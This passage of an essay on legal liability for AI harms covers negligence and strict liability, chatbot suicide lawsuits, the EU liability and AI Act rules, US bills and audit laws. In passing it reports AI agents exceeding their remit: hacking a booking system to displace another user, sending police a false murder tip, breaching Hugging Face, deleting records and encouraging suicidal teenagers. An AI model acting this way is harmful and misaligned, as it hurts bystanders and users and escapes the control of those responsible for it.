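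A common defence of the rule is that the software firm helped cause the entire loss, not 30% of it, because there would have been no fire if it had tested the assistant properly. This defence works well in cases like this one, but it is less convincing when a company's mistake made only a slight difference. The rule also suits the policy claim's aim of binding those who can change their conduct, because a software firm that might have to pay for its partners' mistakes has a reason to choose careful ones and insist that they carry insurance.

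It is less obvious that the firm should pay the electrician's share. The homeowner hired him and could have asked whether he was insured, while the software firm had never heard of him. A model law that American law commissioners drafted in 1977 offers a compromise by dividing the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The homeowner would bear $2,500 of the electrician's $20,000, the software firm $7,500 and the shops $10,000, so she would recover $87,500.

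That is probably the fairest result for the garage fire. The case for full joint and several liability is stronger when the victims are bystanders who did nothing wrong, like Benavides Leon and Angulo. They had not chosen McGee or his car and could not have checked whether he was able to pay.

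## Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A court divides damages among several parties only after finding at least one of them liable, and the legal standard determines how much the victim must prove. In a negligence case she has to prove that the defendant was careless, and in a product liability case that the product was defective. Under strict liability she has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused her loss. The responsibility claim fits negligence best, because premise 3 and a negligence case both depend on what a firm could have known and done. But many supporters of the policy claim want strict liability, which compensates victims even when nobody deserves blame.

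### The Hand formula

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The employee who should have been looking after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

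B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so P must be the reduction in probability that the precaution would have achieved. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and a better containment system would lower the chance to 1%. That reduction is worth 1% × $500 million, or $5 million. A developer that leaves the system out is therefore negligent if it costs $2 million but not if it costs $8 million. In the second case, the victims bear the loss unless liability is strict.

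| What the developer did before the accident | Who bears the loss under negligence | Who bears the loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a $2 million containment system | Developer | Developer |
| Left out an $8 million containment system | Victims | Developer |
| Installed the system, but the accident happened anyway | Victims | Developer |

Strict liability would not make the developer buy the $8 million system, which would save it only $5 million in expected damages. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that in theory both standards give firms the same reason to take worthwhile precautions. They differ in how they affect a firm's decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all. With the $2 million system, the agent still has a 1% chance of causing the loss, an expected cost of $5 million. Suppose the developer would earn $4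 million from the agent after paying for the system. Under negligence it will release the agent, because it has taken enough care to avoid paying damages. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $1 million, so it will keep the agent off the market. That could be a mistake if customers would have gained much more from the agent than its price.

The formula is hard to apply to AI because nobody can say with confidence whether an agent's chance of causing such a loss is 2% or 0.02%. At 0.02%, halving the chance would be worth only $50,000, so leaving out the $2 million system would be reasonable. Courts therefore tend to look at what other firms do, but Axios notes that norms about reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging.

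A company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few other owners supplied radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer of the health algorithm could not excuse its choice to predict cost just by showing that its competitors did the same.

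### When software counts as a product

Product liability is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it strict liability. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design. A bottler has to pay for injuries caused by a bottle with a cracked neck, however carefully it inspected its bottles. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software usually concern its design or its warnings. In design cases, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, a test close to the Hand formula. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

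The plaintiff first has to show that a product hurt her. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for the error. The court suggested that software might be different if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot is software, but it can hurt people through what they read, as the encyclopedia did.

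*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on which side of this line chatbots fall. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI. According to George Mason University (2026), Garcia mainly alleged that personalised content from the chatbot contributed to his decision. The company replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

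In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including the product liability claim. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats that claim as a sign of where courts are heading. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's objections to its defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not her objections to ideas or expressions within it. Conway was not prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

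The plaintiffs in the social media addiction cases rely on a similar distinction between expression and design, which is harder to draw for a chatbot. A social media company can argue that a stranger made a harmful video, but a chatbot's developer trained the model that wrote the words. A reply that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts may therefore be both expression and evidence of a bad design.

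It was premature for a Politico writer, quoted by George Mason University, to call Conway's opinion AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". Judges have to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

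OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company that August for negligence and for selling a defective product without adequate warnings. They allege that OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. George Mason University counts seven suits filed in California in 2025 that blame OpenAI for users' suicides. In 2026, Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and what some plaintiffs call a "dangerous public nuisance".

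The flagged messages matter for premise 3 because they suggest that OpenAI had the information it needed to notice the danger. Acting on them might also have been little burden. It is harder to estimate how much harm an intervention would have prevented, since cutting off someone in distress can also be dangerous. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they showed that a specific change, such as alerting a parent, was likely to help.

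Software can also change after a customer starts using it. UIC Law Library points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later, which makes it unclear which design a court should judge. Under American product law, courts mostly judge a product as it was when sold, a rule that works better for household appliances than for a model whose developer updates it every few weeks.

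### The European Union's directive

European Union legislation has answered several questions that American courts are still deciding case by case. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and according to its preamble this includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them online.

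The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by a defect, whether or not it was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, the victim can claim from the system's importer or the developer's authorised representative. A company that substantially modifies a system outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A deployer that only uses the system generally isn't liable as a manufacturer, but it may still be liable for negligence under national law. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

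The victim still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
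- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such defects. If a case is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

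Suppose the software in an insulin pump gives a patient five times her normal dose and she collapses. She does not know why the software gave that dose. Under the directive, she could use the pump's log to show an obvious malfunction, and medical evidence to show that such an overdose typically causes a collapse. The manufacturer would then have to prove another explanation, such as that she had changed the settings herself.

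Liability under the directive is not fully strict, because a manufacturer can usually avoid it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence leaves some of the responsibility gap open, although it depends on what anyone could have known, not only on what the manufacturer knew. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the software is under its control.

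The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not help the applicant refused a loan by a biased tool, the Dutch parents or Arup. The seller whose records an agent deleted would also recover nothing, because the records were for business use.

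Wrong advice may also fall outside product liability. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble still excludes information. A court will have to decide whether bad advice from a chatbot is a fault in the software or just information, much as Conway had to separate the app from the ideas in it.

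In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have kept the fault requirement but made fault and causation easier to prove, including in discrimination cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of discriminatory systems in Europe therefore have to rely on discrimination, data protection and national liability law. The EU has made it easier to claim for the physical injuries that product law has always covered than for the harms critics cite most often.

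### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress have proposed several.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligent design or warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 |
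| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking that follows from poor safeguards or reckless use | Senate bill, introduced autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm to others, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft, released October 2026 |

The broadest bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court (US Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

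The bill includes two claims based on negligence, one based on broken promises and one based on strict liability, according to Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). The strict liability claim applies even to a careful developer, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, but the victim must still show that the system was unreasonably dangerous. A developer normally need not warn about open and obvious risks, but under the bill courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

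Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025)). This would spare small businesses that had little control over a model. It would also protect deployers that put an unmodified system to an obviously unsuitable use, like the shops that offered electricians untested advice about cables.

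The bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, covers only hacking. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intent and is therefore a poor fit for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley said that companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). 葉 (2026) reports stricter terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators propose AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks"). A developer could face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agents could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

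Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has gone furthest towards strict liability. Stanciuc reports that her draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, which matters because people hurt by someone else's agent have no contract with its developer.

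None of the three had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027. State legislatures may act sooner. In July the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published two model bills for states to adopt. One would impose strict liability when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute (2026)). The other would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and bar it from arguing that the model "acted on its own" (Future of Life Institute (2026)). This second bill would put something close to the responsibility claim into law.

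### The administration's case for lawsuits

Trump administration officials also want developers to pay for harm, but they think existing law is enough. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Many Republicans add that regulation would hold America back in competition with China.

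There is a respectable economic argument for this position. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when firms know more about their risks than regulators do. AI developers know far more about their systems than any agency does. Lawsuits also cost the public nothing until somebody gets hurt. And a developer that expects to pay for any kind of accident has a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator has thought of.

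But Shavell also found that liability works badly when victims are unlikely to sue or firms cannot pay. Axios describes an Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a sold-out fitness class, removing someone else. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a lost place in a class, even if agents did this thousands of times a day.

Officials also assume that existing law makes developers liable, which is uncertain. Stanciuc cites law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody might be liable for an agent's conduct, even where the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. An administration that wants liability to replace regulation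 therefore has good reason to support bills that extend liability. Yet Hawley's call for new AI laws, including his liability bill, puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call.

### Whether courts will adopt strict liability

Judges could extend strict liability without waiting for Congress. American courts already apply it to *abnormally dangerous* activities such as blasting with explosives. They mainly consider whether an activity remains very dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Many also weigh its value to the community.

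Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI is ultrahazardous because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully eliminate. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger from AI agents. At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted his bill, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the flexibility of existing common law but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

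Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He is probably right about AI in general. Chatbots are widely used, most conversations hurt nobody, and some residual risk is not enough to justify strict liability, since cars have that too. Porcaro's main example is also weaker support for his case than it seems. He cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but that delay suggests poor monitoring, which a court could treat as ordinary negligence.

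A narrower strict liability claim might succeed against organisations that test hacking agents with the agents' usual restraints removed. Few organisations do this, and an escape can do great damage, so a court could call such testing abnormally dangerous without saying the same of a chatbot that helps with homework. Otherwise plaintiffs will have to show that a developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards stronger controls, as they have in computer security.

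### Open models and small firms

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability could curtail the development of such models. If a model causes an average of $10 of harm per user each year, a company that charges $240 for a subscription can cover its liability by raising the price to $250. A university that gives its model away has no price to raise, and it cannot see how people use the model or withdraw it after an accident.

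Exempting open models would create a different problem, because they can be as dangerous as closed ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but developers cannot monitor or recall these models, which is a reason for more care before release. An exemption would also reward a company for giving up control of a model it thought risky.

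As a compromise, the EU exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. The exemption protects volunteers and many researchers, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for any resulting defect in the product. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

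The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that use their models but can barely test or fix them. Its product liability bill would void those contract terms. This seems fair when the fault lies in the model, but less so when a small firm sells the model for a purpose the developer warned against. The bill partly addresses this by basing each party's share of liability on its actual contribution to the harm.

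Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for every mistake a law firm makes with its model may prefer to sell legal services itself, since it could then control how people use the model. Liability would then make the system safer but concentrate more of the economy in a few AI companies, a concentration that many critics of the industry also oppose.

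### Proving that the system caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to prove causation. Where victims do have to prove fault, doing so is sometimes easy. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software.

Causation is much harder to prove when the same harm often happens without AI. Suppose a hospital's old method for reading scans missed the cancer in 10 of every 1,000 patients who had it, and a faulty new system misses 14. The system is responsible for four extra missed cancers, but nobody can tell which four. Each of the 14 patients can show only a 4 in 14 chance, about 29%, that the old method would have caught their cancer. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so if the statistics are the only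 evidence, all 14 lose and the developer pays nothing for the four extra missed cancers.

Families suing over chatbots face a similar difficulty, because suicide usually has several causes. Unlike the cancer patients, they may have a transcript that shows what the chatbot said and how the person responded. No liability standard can provide such facts if nobody recorded them. The EU's presumptions could help someone with psychological injuries, but a defendant can rebut them with evidence of another cause.

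### Defendants who cannot pay

A plaintiff who wins a case will collect little if the defendant has no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). If the sale raised only that amount, creditors would recover on average less than 40 cents on the dollar, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims are usually paid only after secured lenders.

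Character.AI was losing money on its basic business, so its bankruptcy seems to be weak evidence for opponents of liability who might argue that lawsuits destroy AI companies. Drawing on 404 Media's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing at $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company said that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, and they probably did.

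The sale also puts creditors' interests in conflict with users'. The assets for sale include users' private conversations, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened, and Jones urged the court to postpone the auction scheduled for 1 December until the court knew whether the company had collected its data lawfully. Selling the conversations could raise more money for creditors, possibly including injured families, by exposing other users' secrets.

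The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens deterrence. Suppose the developer of the agent in the Hand example has only $20 million in assets, so that is the most it can lose. Under strict liability, the $2 million containment system would save it 1% × $20 million, or $200,000. Under negligence, installing the system would free it from liability altogether, saving it 2% × $20 million, or $400,000. Under either standard, the developer would have no financial reason to spend the $2 million, even though the system would save the public $5 million.

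One answer is to let victims sue a richer company that contributed to the harm, as Garcia did with Google. Another is to make developers buy insurance before they release dangerous systems. An insurer that might have to pay $500 million would ask about the missing containment system and charge more until the developer installed it.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Some losses are too large for any company or insurer to cover, so a court could not collect enough money after a catastrophe. To discourage developers from risking such losses, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making them pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

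Suppose releasing a model with a certain weakness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident costing $50 million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer can mostly ignore that loss because it could never pay $10 trillion. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay 10% × $10 billion, or $1 billion, which matches the expected loss from the catastrophe. It would then have a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk of catastrophe.

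The proposal would require considerable changes in the law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award of 526 times the compensation partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far greater losses.

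Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and jurors could not reliably choose between the two using evidence from the smaller accident. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would at least involve people who estimate risks for a living, but insurers have little more experience of AI catastrophes than juries do.

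Awards of this size would also give companies a strong reason to hide small accidents, which can already go unnoticed for months. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the company apparently found out only when it searched its logs. A developer facing a $10 billion award for a minor accident might prefer not to search its logs, so Weil's proposal would probably work only alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents.

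## Rules that apply before harm occurs

Courts usually act after somebody is harmed. A duty to test a system, keep records or report incidents applies earlier, whether or not harm follows. Many supporters of the policy claim want these duties as well as lawsuits, because some harms rarely reach a court.

### Harms that lawsuits miss

Suppose a company sells landlords a tenant-screening tool, and a fault in it overcharges 50,000 tenants $40 each in fees, a total of $2 million. A $300,000 test would have revealed the fault. Under the Hand formula the company was negligent to skip the test, but no tenant will hire a lawyer to recover $40. The tenants could sue as a group if they knew about the fault, but each sees only their own bill. If there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers the fault and wins back the $2 million, the company's expected liability is $200,000, which is less than the cost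 of the test.

People often do not know that software played a part in a decision about them. The applicant whose bank refused her a loan may assume that an officer judged her application. Even if she suspects the scoring tool, the software company and the bank hold the training data, the test results and the other applicants' scores. Even with lawyers and a court to help them, the job applicants suing Workday failed to get the company's own bias tests. If the law made firms tell applicants when they use such software and keep records, she would at least know whom to complain about and what to ask for.

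Duties also have drawbacks that liability avoids. Every firm has to comply, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone, and legislators must decide in advance which precautions to require. A firm may also produce the required documents without making its system safer.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for hiring, lending and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

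The Act's main roles are provider and deployer. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a *provider* develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The term roughly means a developer, but it also covers a company that sells a system somebody else built. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. One body can be both, as the Dutch tax authority would have been with its childcare model.

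In the loan example, the software company is the provider. It would have to look for and reduce risks, check that its training data are representative enough, document how the tool works and assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The data check should have shown that the old lending records included hardly anyone from the applicant's neighbourhood.

The bank is the deployer. Its duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are lighter:

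- It must follow the provider's instructions and watch how the system performs.
- It must give the job of overseeing the system to people with the training and authority to do it.
- It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.
- If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

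The Dutch reviewers received no explanation of a high score, so they could hardly have provided the oversight the second duty requires. The last duty seems too weak, because the bank may have lawfully deleted the logs by the time someone learns, a year after being rejected, that the tool was faulty.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A bank would do the last of these if it used a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants.

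The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Otherwise, the bank would be responsible for a model it could not examine. Since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, the required help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

However, a company owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is large, because an AI company could put that prohibition in its terms, sell its chatbot to banks and leave them with the duties. Another paragraph of the same article limits the exception's effect by requiring anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access the system's provider will get. It is unclear how the two paragraphs fit together when the supplier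 has forbidden the use.

It is also not always clear what counts as a substantial modification. The definition covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Companies update AI systems constantly, and in June the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE.

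### The delay to the high-risk rules

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legislators made this change in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and explained in its preamble that the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

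Unfinished standards are a reasonable excuse for the delay, since a firm can't easily prove that it meets them. But people who apply for jobs and loans in the meantime go without the rules' protection. The Dutch government began using its risk model on parents in 2013, so European legislators have had a long time to consider this kind of system.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but it replaced the law before it took effect. The original act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new act drops that duty, along with compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Davis Polk, 2026), leaving mostly a duty to inform people.

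Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A developer must tell deployers its system's purpose, known harmful uses, types of training data and known limitations, and must notify them of important updates.

A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the part the system played in it. On request, the deployer must name the system and its developer, let the person correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a trained human reconsider the case. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the system.

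| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Reduce risks and assess the system before selling it | Tell deployers about uses, data, limitations and updates |
| What the affected person learns | That the deployer is using the system | That the deployer is using it, and its role in any adverse decision |
| Human involvement | Trained staff oversee the system | A trained reviewer reconsiders on request, where commercially reasonable |
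| How long deployers keep records | At least six months, for logs | At least three years |
| Start | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's act exempts much of what critics complain about. It does not cover advertising, content moderation or fraud prevention. Hospitals subject to federal health privacy law, and the companies that process patient data for them, are exempt from most of the act's duties except in employment decisions. Nearly all of those duties would therefore not have applied to the health algorithm that under-scored Black patients. A general-purpose chatbot is also exempt if its developer does not market it for the decisions the act covers and has a policy forbidding such use. As in Europe, a developer can move most of the burden to the customer by adding a sentence to its terms.

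When someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the act divides liability between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the software company in the loan example had sold its tool only for choosing whom to send brochures, and the bank used it to refuse loans, the company would not be liable under this section.

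This rule closely follows the responsibility claim because it holds each party responsible for its own choices. It also voids any clause that makes the other side pay for a firm's own part in unlawful discrimination, so the stronger party can't escape liability by contract. A developer can still protect itself against liability for uses it never intended. The act does not create joint and several liability, so unless existing law provides it, the applicant could lose the software company's whole share of the damages if that company went bankrupt.

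Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability terms may lead firms to keep the safeguards the law no longer requires. That is plausible for a large vendor with a lot to lose. But an assessment that finds bias can be used as evidence against the firm that wrote it, so a cautious lawyer may advise against writing one.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 firms will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general published draft rules in August. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI, which was pending in May according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), could still delay the start date.

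### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on whether preventive duties work comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could miss the age bias that applicants allege against Workday. The law also doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio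 except publish it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices. Nobody outside the firms could tell how many were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters still have the final say. Almost all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results decided the law did not apply to them.

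The students' figures cover the first months of a new law, when employers may still have been learning about it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a later audit of the city department that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that city officials found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

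The department had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, and they have little basis for a complaint if the employer has posted no notice, so the low number is not a sign that they were content. A law meant to help people who cannot detect a harm should not depend on them to report it.

The city has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but the law's scope would still let employers judge whether they are covered.

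### TikTok Lite and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to children and to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Platforms must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

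In April 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission asked to see the risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had launched the programme without assessing its addictive effects, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

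The case took 105 days, while the American addiction suits took years to reach a jury. The Commission only had to show that TikTok might have skipped an assessment, not that the app had made anyone ill. But it never ruled that TikTok had broken the law, and the company could easily give up a new rewards scheme in two countries. Making TikTok change the feed, which its income depends on, would be a much harder test of the rules.

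Two differences from New York probably matter most. The number of users determines which platforms the Digital Services Act covers, so TikTok could not decide that it was exempt. The Commission also asked for the document instead of waiting for a user to complain. Colorado's attorney general will have powers to investigate but few staff, so the office may wait for complaints as New York did. Colorado's applicants will at least get an explanation when a system counts against them, which they can take to a lawyer to see whether they have a claim under existing discrimination law.

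### Regulating uses or models

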